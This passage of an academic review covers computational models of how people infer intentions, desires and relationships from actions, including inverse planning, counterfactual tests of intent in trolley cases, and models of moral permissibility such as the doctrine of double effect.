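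This explains why we can learn more about what someone wants from some choices than from others. Sam might mow on a mild, dry morning whether he cares a lot about the lawn or only a little, but if he mows in heavy rain, he must care a lot. Refusals are more informative when mowing is easy, so if he won't mow even in perfect weather with a borrowed ride-on mower, he can't care much.

Children seem to reason like this. In one experiment, five-year-olds watched a puppet choose crackers over cookies when both were equally near, and cookies over crackers when the cookies were nearer. The puppet had picked each treat once, but the children recognised that he preferred crackers. In another experiment, children learned that one puppet preferred crackers and that another liked both treats equally. Both puppets then took cookies from a low box and left crackers on a high one. When asked which puppet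 couldn't climb, the children picked the one who preferred crackers, although neither puppet had tried to climb.

Children's inferences about how much effort an action takes also affect how they evaluate others. Two-year-olds watched one puppet work a toy on the first try and another succeed only after several tries. Both puppets then refused to help someone work the toy. The children judged the less competent puppet to be nicer, presumably because helping would have taken it more effort.

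Assuming that people act rationally can lead us to judge them unfairly. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that when someone fails to help at little cost, we may conclude that they don't care, when in fact they wanted to help but planned badly. Costs and rewards can also be hard to separate. A woman running up a hill may be putting up with the run to see the view, or she may enjoy running. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues propose that people start by assuming that actions are costly and outcomes rewarding, and consider other explanations only if that assumption doesn't explain the behavior.

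To model goals that concern other people, Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, made one agent's reward depend on another's:

helper's reward = ρ × (other agent's expected reward) − cost of the helper's action

An agent with a positive ρ wants to help, one with a negative ρ wants to hinder, and the further ρ is from zero, the more the agent cares. Actions as different as pushing someone towards a flower, clearing a boulder from their path and stepping out of their way can all count as attempts to help because they raise the other agent's expected reward.

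Ullman and colleagues showed twenty adults 96 clips of a large and a small figure in a maze and asked whether the large one wanted to reach a flower, reach a tree, help or hinder. Inverse planning had an overall correlation of 0.83 with their judgments, compared with 0.77 for a model that used ten visual cues. The advantage was modest, although the cue model had been fitted directly to the participants' answers. Inverse planning did about equally well for all four goals, with correlations from 0.77 to 0.86, and the two models differed more clearly when the results for social goals and object goals were separated. Inverse planning infers what the large figure is trying to do, but intending to help is not the same as helping, as Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg (2026) point out in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*.

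### Sharing a burrito

Until recently, most of these models left out the relationship between the people involved. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, published in September, treat a relationship as part of the environment, rather like a wall. They add a social cost to the physical one:

cost of an action = effort + risk × (1 − I)^γ

Here I is how intimate the relationship is, from 0 to 1, and risk is how far the action exposes two people to each other, for instance through saliva or secrets. The exponent γ sets how quickly discomfort falls as intimacy rises. Suppose γ is 1 and two people are sharing a burrito. Biting from the same burrito has a risk of 4 and takes no effort, while fetching a knife to cut it has no risk and takes an effort of 2. For colleagues with I = 0.1, the discomfort of sharing bites is 3.6, which is more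 than the effort of fetching the knife, so they should fetch it. For a couple with I = 0.9, the discomfort is 0.4, so they should share bites.

Chen and colleagues ran six experiments with 1,554 participants, who read short stories about two people and rated how much the pair wanted something, how close they were or how much effort the alternatives would take. Participants took two people biting the same burrito as a sign of closeness, but a weaker sign if the pair really wanted the burrito or if a knife was hard to get. When participants knew the relationship was formal, they took the shared bites as a sign that the pair really wanted the food.

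The full model's predictions correlated at about 0.99 with people's average changes of opinion in each of the three pairs of experiments. The two rival models were not very strong, because one had no term for relationships and the other had none for desire or effort, so neither could reproduce all the judgments. New material provides a better test. With weights estimated only from the food stories, the full model's predictions still correlated at 0.977 with people's judgments of stories about things like sharing a bed, borrowing a hairbrush or confiding the details of a breakup.

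Chen and colleagues also try to limit the computation. A language model proposes a few things that the pair could have done instead and rates each for effort, risk and how well it satisfies the goal. The planning model then compares only those. This makes it more plausible that people reason in detail about other minds in everyday life, where nobody could consider every possible action. Chen and colleagues leave open how people themselves come up with the alternatives.

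Even a correlation of 0.99 doesn't show how people reach their judgments. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum noted that their results fit two long-standing theories equally well: that people have a theory of how agents behave and apply it in reverse, or that they imagine themselves in the agent's place and use their own planning abilities. To distinguish the two, researchers could measure how each observer plans and check whether this predicts how the same person interprets others. The existing results do support a claim about what information people use, because models that leave out costs, false beliefs or relationships make errors in the cases where those things matter.

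### Why this doesn't yet identify side effects

In the mazes and food-truck scenes, an agent's movements change little besides its own position, so there are no side effects to consider. Sam's mowing has several effects, and knowing what he wants and believes isn't enough to tell which ones he intended.

Suppose he values a tidy lawn at 5, waking the neighbours at 1 because he is still annoyed about the party, and the effort of getting up to mow at −3. The total is 3, so he mows. A model that infers these values correctly can predict what he does, but you can't tell from the total that he is mowing for the sake of the lawn. That requires the counterfactual test. Without the neighbours the total would be 2 and he would still mow, but without the long grass it would be −2 and he wouldn't.

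Means are harder still to infer. Suppose instead that Sam doesn't care whether the neighbours sleep, but their car is parked on the edge of his grass and he can't finish mowing until they come out and move it. As in the original story, he wants a tidy lawn and expects the neighbours to wake. But now he is running the mower partly to get them up. Their waking has become a means because his plan for finishing the lawn depends on it. A model needs to represent that dependence, for instance in an influence diagram, a graph of an agent's decisions, the events they affect and the resulting utilities.

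## How can a model tell an intended outcome from a foreseen side effect?

In 2015, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used influence diagrams to combine inverse planning with the counterfactual test. Each diagram has a node for every decision, event and gain or loss in utility, and an arrow from one node to another means the second depends on the first. In the story about the badly parked car, arrows run from Sam's mowing to the neighbours waking, then to the car moving, then to the finished lawn. In the original story, no arrow leads from the neighbours waking to the finished lawn.

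### From a diagram to an intention

A policy settles every decision in the diagram. Its expected utility is

EU(σ) = [sum over every outcome ζ of P(ζ | σ) U(ζ)]

Here σ is the policy, an outcome ζ assigns a value to every node, and U(ζ) is the sum of the utility nodes' values. The best policy, σ*, has the highest expected utility.

The model then picks a single outcome to stand for what the agent expects, the best foreseen outcome F:

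F = the outcome ζ with the highest U(ζ) × P(ζ | σ*)

If the agent knows exactly what each action will lead to, F is what will happen, including side effects. A counterfactual test separates these side effects from intended outcomes. An intention is a set of nodes with the values they have in F. Removing the whole set from the diagram must change the best policy, and removing only part of it must not.

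Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues adapted this test from theories of causation, in which, roughly, an event is a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. Here the effect is the agent's choice of plan, so the intended outcomes are the ones that explain that choice.

### Three trolley tracks

The test cases all involve a runaway trolley and an agent, Hank, standing by a switch. In the side-track case, the trolley is heading for five people, and throwing the switch sends it down a siding, where it kills one man. In the loop-track case, the siding curves back to the main line, so the trolley would still kill the five if hitting the man on the loop didn't stop it.

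Suppose Hank values each life at 1 and measures every outcome against doing nothing. The model also subtracts a small amount for acting, which Kleiman-Weiner (2018) set at 0.05 in a later version, in *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence*. The table shows the value to Hank of throwing the switch, first with every event included and then with one removed.

| Event removed | Side track | Loop track |
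|---|---|---|
| None | 5 − 1 − 0.05 = 3.95 | 5 − 1 − 0.05 = 3.95 |
| The five survive | −1.05 | −1.05 |
| The trolley hits the man | 4.95 | −0.05 |
| The man dies | 4.95 | 4.95 |

Hank throws the switch if the value is above zero. In the side-track case, only the survival of the five affects that decision, so he intends to save them and the man's death is a side effect. In the loop case, he also intends the trolley to hit the man, because otherwise it would go on to kill the five. But he would still throw the switch if the man could survive the collision, so he doesn't intend to kill him.

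Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues devised the side-side track case to show why a model needs to consider whole plans. One person is on the main track and five are on the side track, but a second switch can send the trolley from the side track onto an empty siding. If Hank throws the first switch, the trolley heads for five people instead of one, which looks appalling unless he is going to throw the second switch too. In this table, each death counts as −1 and each throw of a switch as −0.05.

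| Plan | Everyone present | Nobody on the main track | Nobody on the side track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Throw the first switch only | −5.05 | −5.05 | −0.05 |
| Throw both switches | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The best plan is to throw both switches. If nobody were on the main track, Hank would do nothing, and if nobody were on the side track, he would throw only the first switch. He therefore intends to save the one and to spare the five. If he couldn't throw the second switch, he would leave the first alone, so when he throws the first, he already intends to throw the second. Without the small penalty for acting, throwing one switch and throwing both would be equally good when the side track is empty, and the test would not clearly show that he intends to spare the five.

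The rule also works for accidents like the one in which Alice runs over Bob without recognising him. Kleiman-Weiner's thesis discusses a similar case, in which Louis is on his way to kill his uncle, loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Because Louis didn't know the pedestrian was his uncle, he would have preferred to miss him, so he didn't intend to run him over.

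### How the diagram affects the verdict

The modeller has to decide how finely to divide up events, and this can change which outcomes count as intended. In the loop case, hitting the man and killing him must be separate nodes for the killing to count as unintended. If a single node stands for both, removing it means that the trolley kills the five, so Hank counts as intending to kill.

It also isn't always clear what removing a node means. If the collision is removed from the loop diagram, the diagram must still specify where the trolley goes. In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, Ashton (2021) therefore restates the rule: forbid the node to take its foreseen value, let everything that depends on it follow as usual, and check whether the best policy changes. The calculations above use this version.

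The requirement that the set be as small as possible causes more trouble. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues draw the intention in the side-track case as a whole chain, from throwing the switch to the survival of the five. But removing a single link is enough to change Hank's decision, so the definition, read strictly, gives several intentions with one node each. A natural fix is to say that Hank intends every node that belongs to at least one of the smallest sets.

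The number of smallest sets depends on whether the five lives share a node. Suppose, in a calculation that is not in the 2015 paper, that each survivor has a separate node worth 1. After removing three of them, throwing the switch is worth 2 − 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, so Hank still throws it. After removing four, it is worth 1 − 1 − 0.05 = −0.05, so he doesn't. Any four survivors therefore form a smallest set. There are five ways to choose four, so the definition yields five competing intentions, each leaving out one of the people he saves. Without the 0.05 penalty for acting, removing four would leave Hank indifferent, and only removing all five would make him refuse.

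The repair makes all five survivors count as intended again, but it can also make trivial outcomes count. Suppose Hank enjoys watching trolleys take the bend onto the siding, and this pleasure is worth 0.1 to him. If the five survivors share a node, the pleasure is a side effect, because he would throw the switch without it and wouldn't throw it for the pleasure alone. If each survivor has a separate node, removing four of them leaves a value of 0.05, so he still throws the switch. Removing the pleasure too would stop him, so the pleasure now belongs to a smallest set and he counts as intending it.

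Ashton found a related problem in the case of a plane owner who blows up the plane for the insurance. If the owner has two policies and either payout would be worth the crime, removing one payout at a time suggests that the owner intended neither. (The test treats the passengers' deaths as unintended however many policies there are, and *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) notes that such rules never treat side effects as intended.) Ashton suggests testing several outcomes together, or merging events that have the same causes and are either all desirable or all undesirable to the agent. Merging would solve the problem for the payouts and the five lives. But it would also merge Hank's pleasure in the bend with the lives he saves, since both depend on which track the trolley takes.

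These puzzles are common. Kleiman-Weiner notes in his thesis that people usually have many reasons for what they do, and that several of these together often give them more than enough reason to act.

The formula for F can also go wrong when every possible outcome is bad. Suppose an operation is a patient's best option, but it leads to mild pain (−1) with probability 0.9 and severe pain (−5) with probability 0.1. The products of probability and utility are −0.9 and −0.5, so the formula picks severe pain as the "best foreseen outcome". Adding 10 to all the utilities would change none of the surgeon's choices, but the products would become 8.1 and 0.5, and the formula would pick mild pain.

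### Inferring intentions, desires and norms together

So far we have assumed that we know what Hank values. An onlooker often doesn't. If Hank turns the trolley away from his brother and onto two strangers, he may want the strangers dead, or he may follow a norm, in the sense of what people ought to do, that puts loved ones first. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues infer his intention I, desires D and norms N together from his action A:

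P(I, D, N | A) ∝ P(D, N) × P(I | D, N) × P(A | I)

P(D, N) is the observer's prior over desires and norms. Desires and norms determine the utilities in the diagram, and planning in that diagram gives P(I | D, N), the probability of the intention given those desires and norms. P(A | I) is the probability of the action given the intention.

Turning these products into probabilities requires dividing them by P(A), the overall probability of the action. This is hard to calculate, so the researchers used rejection sampling. The program draws desires and norms at random from the prior, builds the diagram and works out what an agent with those desires and norms would do. It keeps the sample if the agent would have done what Hank did and discards it otherwise. After many rounds, the share of kept samples in which the agent intends to kill estimates the probability that Hank intended to kill.

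The model's prior includes a 10% chance that the agent wants as many people as possible to die. If he does not, there is a 5% chance for each track that he wants the people on it dead. There is a 55% chance that he puts loved ones first, in which case his brother counts as much as 30 strangers. The model also multiplies the value of each track by random noise, so a well-meaning agent sometimes makes a surprising choice.

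We can calculate the probabilities exactly from these numbers if we ignore the small penalty for acting. The figures in the table come from that calculation and do not appear in the paper.

| Hank saves | Hank kills | Probability that he intends to kill |
|---|---|---|
| Five strangers | One stranger | 8% |
| One stranger | One stranger | 19% |
| One stranger | Two strangers | 29% |
| One stranger | Five strangers | 49% |
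| His brother | Two strangers | 12% |

In the model, the probability that Hank wants the people on the side track dead is 14.5% before he acts. It falls if he saves five people and one dies, and rises if he kills more people than he saves. His brother's presence provides another explanation for his choice, so the probability that he intended to kill two strangers falls from 29% to 12%, while the probability that he puts loved ones first rises from 55% to 72%. People's judgments in the 2015 experiment showed the same broad pattern.

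Kleiman-Weiner's thesis adds attitudes to risk. Suppose the second switch on the side-side track fails nine times out of ten. Throwing the first switch then kills 4.5 people on average instead of one. If Hank throws it, he might want the five dead, or he might be a gambler who hopes to save everyone. The thesis models attitudes to risk by replacing each utility u with (1 − exp(−ru)) / r, where r is negative for people who like risk. With r = −5, and ignoring any penalty for throwing switches, doing nothing is worth −0.199 and the gamble is worth −0.180, so a well-meaning gambler would take it.

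### The presumption of good intentions

Hank's action in the side-track case, throwing the switch, fits two intentions, as Sam's mowing does. He could be trying to save the five, with the man's death as a side effect, or to kill the man, with the rescue as a side effect. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018), in *Presumed Innocent?*, proposed that people decide between such readings by presuming that someone whose action has good and bad effects intends the good ones.

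In their first experiment, 169 adults read about the side track. Some read nothing about Hank's aim, some read that he wanted to save the five, and the rest read that he wanted to kill the one. All the participants then chose which of these two aims was his reason for throwing the switch. The layout may have made Hank's intentions seem good, because someone who wanted people to die could have left the trolley alone. A second experiment, with 165 adults, therefore put one person on the main track and five on the side track.

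The third experiment tested 133 children aged three to six. In the story, Sally puts up a gate that keeps a squirrel away from five children's cookies but sends it to another child's cookie. The participants said whether Sally made that child sad on purpose.

| Share giving the favourable answer | No aim stated | Good aim stated | Bad aim stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, five saved and one killed | 98% | 98% | 33% |
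| Adults, one saved and five killed | 95% | 98% | 18% |
| Children, not "on purpose" | 66% | 60% | 14% |

When the story didn't state the agent's aim, people answered much as they did when it stated a good one. They didn't always approve of the action, though. With no aim stated, 72% called throwing the switch permissible if it saved five people and killed one, but only 30% did if it saved one and killed five.

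The adults' presumption is far stronger than the prior in the 2015 model, which implies about an even chance that someone who kills five to save one intends to kill. For the model to put that chance at 5%, the prior probability that Hank wants people dead would have to be about 1%. The question's wording may explain part of the gap, because Levine and colleagues made participants choose one reason, whereas the 2015 model allows Hank to intend both effects. But even after reading that Hank wanted to kill the one, a third of the adults in the first experiment said he acted to save the five. Either the presumption is hard to dislodge or some of them overlooked the information.

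The evidence from children is weaker. Of those told that Sally meant to protect the five cookies, 40% still said she made the other child sad on purpose. "On purpose" is close to "intentionally", so the children may not have taken the question to be about what she was trying to achieve.

Levine and colleagues leave open whether people learn the presumption or are born with it. They describe a possible parallel in infants who watch someone pull a cloth with a toy on it. Ten-month-olds can take either the cloth or the toy to be the goal, but they favour the toy if they have already seen that person reach for it. By twelve months, infants assume the person wants the toy even if they haven't seen this. Children might learn what people usually intend in moral cases in a similar way. If so, the presumption could be weaker in children who grow up around more deliberate harm than those in the study,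 most of whom came from fairly stable, non-violent homes.

The presumption seems to conflict with the side-effect asymmetry, in which people call harmful side effects intentional more often than helpful ones. Levine and colleagues reply that the stories used to show this asymmetry reveal the agent's attitude to the side effect, and that the asymmetry is much weaker when people are asked about the agent's intention rather than whether he acted "intentionally".

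### What the rule leaves out

Under the 2015 rule, an agent either intends an outcome or doesn't, but people's judgments of intention come in degrees. In *Précis for "Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence"*, Kleiman-Weiner (2019) suggests this may be partly because observers are unsure what the agent intended. Researchers could test this explanation with a story that states exactly what the agent believed and wanted, as Cushman's did for Jenny. If people still gave intermediate ratings of the agent's intention, uncertainty couldn't fully explain why their judgments come in degrees.

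The rule also leaves out backup plans, because F contains only one course of events. Sam may plan to borrow a mower if his own breaks down, but the rule does not count the borrowing as part of his intention. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues justify this by pointing to efficient planning programs, which plan for likely events and replan when something goes wrong. But F can itself be unlikely, so the rule may classify someone who buys a lottery ticket as intending to win the jackpot. According to the thesis, "hopes" would be a better word, and a hope might cover any reasonably good outcome, such as a smaller prize.

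The rule also assumes that the agent chooses the best policy. Ashton calls this a strong assumption, since people are not fully rational and others may not know their utilities. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner kept this assumption when they adapted the rule to causal models in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) later reworked their version for AI agents.

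Compagno (2024), in *A Counterfactual View of Intention*, objects to starting from how an ideal agent would choose, and proposes inferring intentions from how people actually behave. If people light fires for warmth rather than light, they should stop lighting them when the room is already warm, but not when it is already bright. This test is still counterfactual, but its answer comes from observation instead of a planning model. It works best for things people do often, so it is less suited to Hank's trolley decision, which he makes only once.

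Softmax choice offers another way to allow for imperfect agents. The original test would then be too easy to pass, because almost any change to the diagram slightly alters a softmax agent's choices. We could instead measure how much removing an outcome lowers the probability of the action. With β = 1, Hank throws the switch in the side-track case with probability 0.98. Removing the survival of the five lowers this to 0.26, while removing the man's death raises it to 0.99. In the loop case, removing the collision lowers the probability to 0.49.

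Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues did not test a rule like this. Such a rule would make intention a matter of degree, and it would give each of the five survivors the same small weight instead of producing competing sets of four. It would still fail for the plane owner with two insurance policies, because the owner would have ample reason to plant the bomb even if one of the payouts were removed.

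## How do inferred intentions affect judgments of moral permissibility?

An onlooker may conclude that Hank threw the switch to save five people and that one man's death was a side effect. Whether Hank was allowed to do it is a further question. The best-known principle connecting the two is the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually credit to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes a 1949 version by Joseph Mangan, in which a person may do something that has both a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold:

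- The act is good in itself, or at least neutral.
- The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
- There is a serious enough reason for allowing the bad effect.

The doctrine is usually illustrated with two bombers. A terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will, while a tactical bomber destroys a military target knowing that just as many civilians will die. The doctrine forbids the terror bombing but can allow the tactical raid. It doesn't excuse every side effect, because the fourth condition requires the good effect to be important enough to justify the harm. Doctors may not treat kidney stones with potentially lethal doses of opiates, even if they only want to stop the pain. Similarly, Sam doesn't intend to wake his neighbours, but the doctrine permits him to mow only if a tidy lawn is worth their lost sleep.

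John Mikhail proposed in 2007 that people apply something like the doctrine of double effect, though few have studied it, much as speakers follow rules of grammar that they can't state. If so, people should judge a harm less permissible when it is a means than when it is a side effect, and they should have trouble explaining why.

### Trolleys on a loop

In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) tested both predictions with about 5,000 website visitors. Of these, 89% said it was permissible to turn a runaway train away from five people and towards one, but only 11% said the same of pushing a heavy man off a footbridge to stop the train. The man on the footbridge is killed as a means of saving the five, but pushing him also involves physical contact and endangers someone the train did not threaten.

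The researchers therefore compared two more similar cases. In the loop-track case, the man's body is needed to stop the trolley. In the other, a heavy object behind him would stop it anyway, so hitting him is only a side effect. In the loop-track case, 56% of people said throwing the switch was permissible, compared with 72% in the case with the heavy object.

People had trouble explaining their judgments. Among those who accepted turning the train but not pushing the man, and whose explanations the researchers could use, 70% did not identify any factual difference between the cases that could account for their answers. There is much less evidence on the loop cases. Only 5.8% of people who saw both versions in one session judged them differently. The researchers later contacted people who had seen just one version and found 68 whose two answers differed, but they had to discard 45 of the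 explanations. Three of the remaining 23 were adequate. These results fit Mikhail's proposal, but they don't show which principle produced the judgments.

Other studies have found a smaller difference or none. *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition* (Feltz and May, 2017) compares four studies of this pair of cases, by Mikhail, Hauser and colleagues, Zimmerman, and May.

| Study | Permissible when the man stops the trolley | Permissible when the object would stop it |
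|---|---|---|
| Mikhail | 48% | 62% |
| Hauser and colleagues | 56% | 72% |
| Zimmerman | 89% | 89% |
| May | 77% | 77% |

Feltz and May combined 101 studies with 24,058 participants. In studies with yes-or-no answers and no physical contact, the odds that someone would accept a harm were 2.18 times as high for a side effect as for a means. If 56% accepted a harm as a means, about 74% would accept it as a side effect, which is close to what Hauser and colleagues found. With contact, the paper gives a ratio of 19, which must be an error because the confidence interval runs from about 4.5 to 11.6. That interval implies a ratio of about 7. Feltz and May conclude that the effect without contact is real but small, and that the studies that missed it probably had too few participants.

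Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, think the important factor is personal force, meaning force that comes from the agent's own muscles and strikes the victim. Their 366 participants rated the loop case and the version with a heavy weight about equally. They gave similar ratings to a man who knocks someone off a narrow footbridge while running across it to reach a switch, and lower ratings only when he deliberately pushed the person aside.

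The same researchers then reanalysed ratings of 19 other dilemmas on a scale where 1 meant forbidden, 4 permissible and 7 obligatory. Without personal force, harms used as a means averaged 3.58 and harms that were side effects averaged 4.25. With personal force, the averages were 2.92 and 4.53. The difference between means and side effects was therefore more than twice as large with personal force, but it was still present without it. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022) reports a study in 45 countries. The study again found the combined effect of force and intention in Western countries, but its results for Eastern and Southern countries were inconclusive.

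*Solving the Trolley Problem* (Greene, 2016) acknowledges that even together, the two factors can't explain why people judge the loop case differently from one in which someone uses a remote control to drop a man through a trapdoor onto the track. In both cases, the man's body stops the trolley and nobody pushes him. The counterfactual rule for intention can't explain the difference either, because it implies that the agent intends the collision in both cases.

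*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) has the largest data set. Averaged across countries, 81% of participants chose to sacrifice one person in the side-track case, 72% in the loop case and 51% in the footbridge case, and the order was the same in every country. However, participants were asked what the man at the scene *should* do, and someone can think an act is permissible without thinking he should do it. The side-track and loop cases also have different track layouts, so comparing them isolates intention less well than the comparison with the heavy object. Awad and colleagues take the shared order as a sign of basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms, but *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* criticises this inference as unsupported.

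### A formula for permissibility

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also built a model of permissibility in 2015. It gives an action two scores between 0 and 1 and takes a weighted average:

intention score = 1 / (1 + exp(−7 × (1 − P − 0.7)))

lives score = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3 × L))

permissibility = 0.8 × intention score + 0.2 × lives score

P is the probability that the agent intended to harm someone, given what he did. L is the expected number of lives saved minus the expected number lost. The result is the model's estimate of how likely someone is to call the action permissible.

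Suppose Hank saves five people but kills one, and an observer thinks there is a 5% chance that he intended harm. The intention score is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.75)) = 0.85, the lives score is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.2)) = 0.77, and permissibility is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.84. If he saves as many people as he kills and the chance of harmful intent is 50%, the intention score is 0.20, the lives score is 0.50, and permissibility is 0.26.

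Almost all of that drop comes from intention. With a 50% chance of harmful intent and four net lives saved, permissibility would be 0.31, so the four lives add only 0.05. The number of lives also affects permissibility indirectly, by changing the chance of harmful intent. The next table applies the formula to the chances calculated earlier from the model's prior. These results are not in the paper.

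| Hank saves | Hank kills | Chance he intends to kill | Intention score | Lives score | Permissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five strangers | One stranger | 8.1% | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| One stranger | One stranger | 18.8% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| One stranger | Two strangers | 29.1% | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| His brother | Two strangers | 12.5% | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| One stranger | Five strangers | 48.6% | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

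The model needs an intention score to explain why killing two people to save one is judged more permissible when the one is a brother than when it is someone else. The lives score is the same whoever is saved, so the difference comes only from the lower chance that the person saving a brother intended harm.

### What the 2015 experiment tested

The experiment had 100 online participants and 11 versions of the side-track case. Each track held one, two or five strangers or Hank's brother, and at least one track always held a single person. Hank threw the switch in every version. Participants answered yes or no to "Was it morally permissible for Hank to throw switch?" They also said whether he threw it "in order to kill" the people on the side track and "in order to not kill" those on the main track. They then used a slider to show whether Hank more likely believed that "all lives should be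 valued equally" or that "only loved ones should be valued".

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared three models of permissibility: the intention score alone, the lives score alone and the weighted average of the two. People judged throwing the switch more permissible when it saved more lives or killed fewer people. They judged killing the brother less permissible than killing a stranger, and saving him less permissible as the number of deaths rose. The weighted average's predictions had an overall correlation of 0.97 with people's judgments.

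A reduced version, which kept only three of the five main parameters, correlated at 0.95. The three were the chance that Hank wants as many people as possible dead, the chance that he puts loved ones first, and how many strangers his brother is worth to him.

These correlations are high, but the researchers chose the parameters to fit the same answers and did not test them on new cases. A correlation also doesn't show whether predictions are consistently too high or too low. The calculation above gives killing two strangers to save one a permissibility of 0.50, but Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues report that participants considered it highly impermissible. Each participant also answered the questions about intention and permissibility together, so disapproval of Hank's choice may have affected what people thought he intended. Kupfer and colleagues' 2026 review describes this kind of backwards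 inference, in which an action's outcome changes how people judge the agent's state of mind.

The experiment also didn't test double effect. In all 11 versions, the deaths on the side track did nothing to help the people on the main track, so a well-meaning Hank never needed their deaths as a means. The versions differed in how much reason they gave people to suspect him of malice. The loop and side-side tracks would have tested whether people object to using someone as a means and whether they consider the whole plan. But the researchers only compared the model's predictions for the loop with earlier findings, and left the side-side track for future experiments.

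We can apply the published parameters to the loop case. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that people find it less permissible than the side-track case because Hank intends the trolley to hit the man. If that counts as intending harm, P is close to 1, the intention score is 0.01 and permissibility is 0.16, far below the 56% that Hauser and colleagues found. If only intending to kill counts, permissibility is 0.81, the same as for the side track. Neither version predicts the modest gap between the two cases that some studies have found. The formula might do better if it weighted intended harms by seriousness, but that would require another parameter and new data.

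### Foreseen harm, blame and luck

A weighted average also differs from the doctrine of double effect, whose conditions must all hold, because a high score on one part can make up for a low score on the other. Suppose Hank sends the trolley into a man to save his own bicycle, and everyone knows that he has nothing against the man. Then P is 0 and L is −1, so the formula gives a permissibility of 0.80, which few people would agree with. The experiment couldn't reveal this problem because Hank always saved at least one person.

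Cushman's 2008 results, in which belief affected judgments more than desire did, suggest the same weakness. In the 2015 formula, a harm that the agent expects but doesn't intend directly affects permissibility only through the lives score, which has a weight of 0.2. Cushman's stories involved no lives to be saved, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. But a model that covers both his stories and the trolley cases would need to give foresight more weight.

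The formula fits better with another of Cushman's findings, that luck made little difference to permissibility ratings. L is an *expected* number of lives, so the formula makes Hank's action equally permissible whether the man on the siding dies or happens to jump clear. Luck affected blame more, so the 2015 formula, which leaves out what actually happened, shouldn't be used as a model of blame.

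### Do intentions matter to permissibility at all?

Some philosophers argue that an agent's intentions have no direct bearing on whether an act really is permissible, whatever their effect on people's judgments. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory next to a children's hospital. She thought it would be strange to tell him that it depends on what his intentions would be. He needs to know about the factory, the hospital and the war, and he can't learn about them by examining his own mind.

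T. M. Scanlon developed this argument in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). We can use a principle to decide what to do or to assess how someone decided. Scanlon argued that double effect seems plausible because people confuse these two uses. On his view, terror bombing is wrong because killing civilians to demoralise the enemy is not among the military purposes that can justify deaths. The bomber's intention shows that he reasoned badly, but it isn't what makes the bombing impermissible. Someone can also act permissibly for a terrible reason. If Hank throws the switch, saving the five, because he hates the man on the siding, we may think much worse of him and still think he was allowed to throw it.

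Defenders of double effect reply that people choose plans, and that an intention is part of the plan. If the civilians took shelter, the terror bomber would look for them elsewhere, while the tactical bomber would go home once the factory was destroyed. So a pilot deciding what he may do can sensibly ask which of these plans he may adopt. The side-side track case seems to support this reply, because whether Hank may throw the first switch depends on whether he means to throw the second. But Scanlon can accept that intentions matter when they help predict what will happen. The disagreement remains in the harder case, where two plans would lead to exactly the same events.

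Another reply is that discrimination can be wrong because of the reasons behind it. It is permissible for an employer to reject an applicant for lack of experience, but not out of contempt for the applicant's race, even if the rejection letter would be the same. Scanlon accepts that reasons can affect permissibility in cases like this, because they change what the action means to the person it affects. But he claims that they don't affect the permissibility of causing the deaths in the bombing and trolley cases in this way.

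According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Warren Quinn revised the doctrine to ask whether an agent deliberately involves the victims in something in order to further a purpose through their involvement. In the loop case, Hank intends the collision but not the death, and would be happy for the man to survive. Quinn's version still counts the man's involvement against throwing the switch. It also makes permissibility depend less on exactly how we describe what Hank intended.

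Survey results can't settle this dispute. They suggest that ordinary judgments of permissibility depend partly on intentions, since what the agent wanted affected Cushman's permissibility ratings. But Cushman's participants, like those in the 2015 experiment, were judging what someone else had already done, and Scanlon would expect people to consider the agent's reasons when doing that. A better test would vary only the agent's aim, and ask some people whether the agent *may* act and others whether he *was allowed* to. If the aim affected only the second group's answers, that would support Scanlon's explanation.

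### Models that use other information

People also judge whether actions are permissible for reasons that have little to do with harmful intent. In 2020, Sydney Levine, Max Kleiman-Weiner and others proposed that people sometimes judge an action by asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do it, which they called universalisation. In one of their stories, a new fishing hook does no damage if a few people use it but would destroy the fish stock if many did. Participants found it less acceptable for one person to use the hook when many others would have liked to use it too.

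A second approach, virtual bargaining, bases judgments of permissibility on what the people affected would have agreed to if they had been able to negotiate. Sam's neighbours might accept an early start if he had to leave for the airport at eight and promised to mow at noon for the rest of the summer. This approach can explain why breaking a rule sometimes seems fine even when nobody has given permission. It is harder to apply to the trolley case, because the answer depends on when the imagined bargain takes place. Six people who didn't yet know where they would be standing might all agree that Hank should save the five, but the man on the siding would probably refuse once he knew where he was.

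Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, start instead from how much people value each other's welfare. An agent i who cares about others has the utility

Uᵢ = (1 − γ) × i's own welfare + γ × [sum over every other person j of αᵢⱼ × j's welfare]

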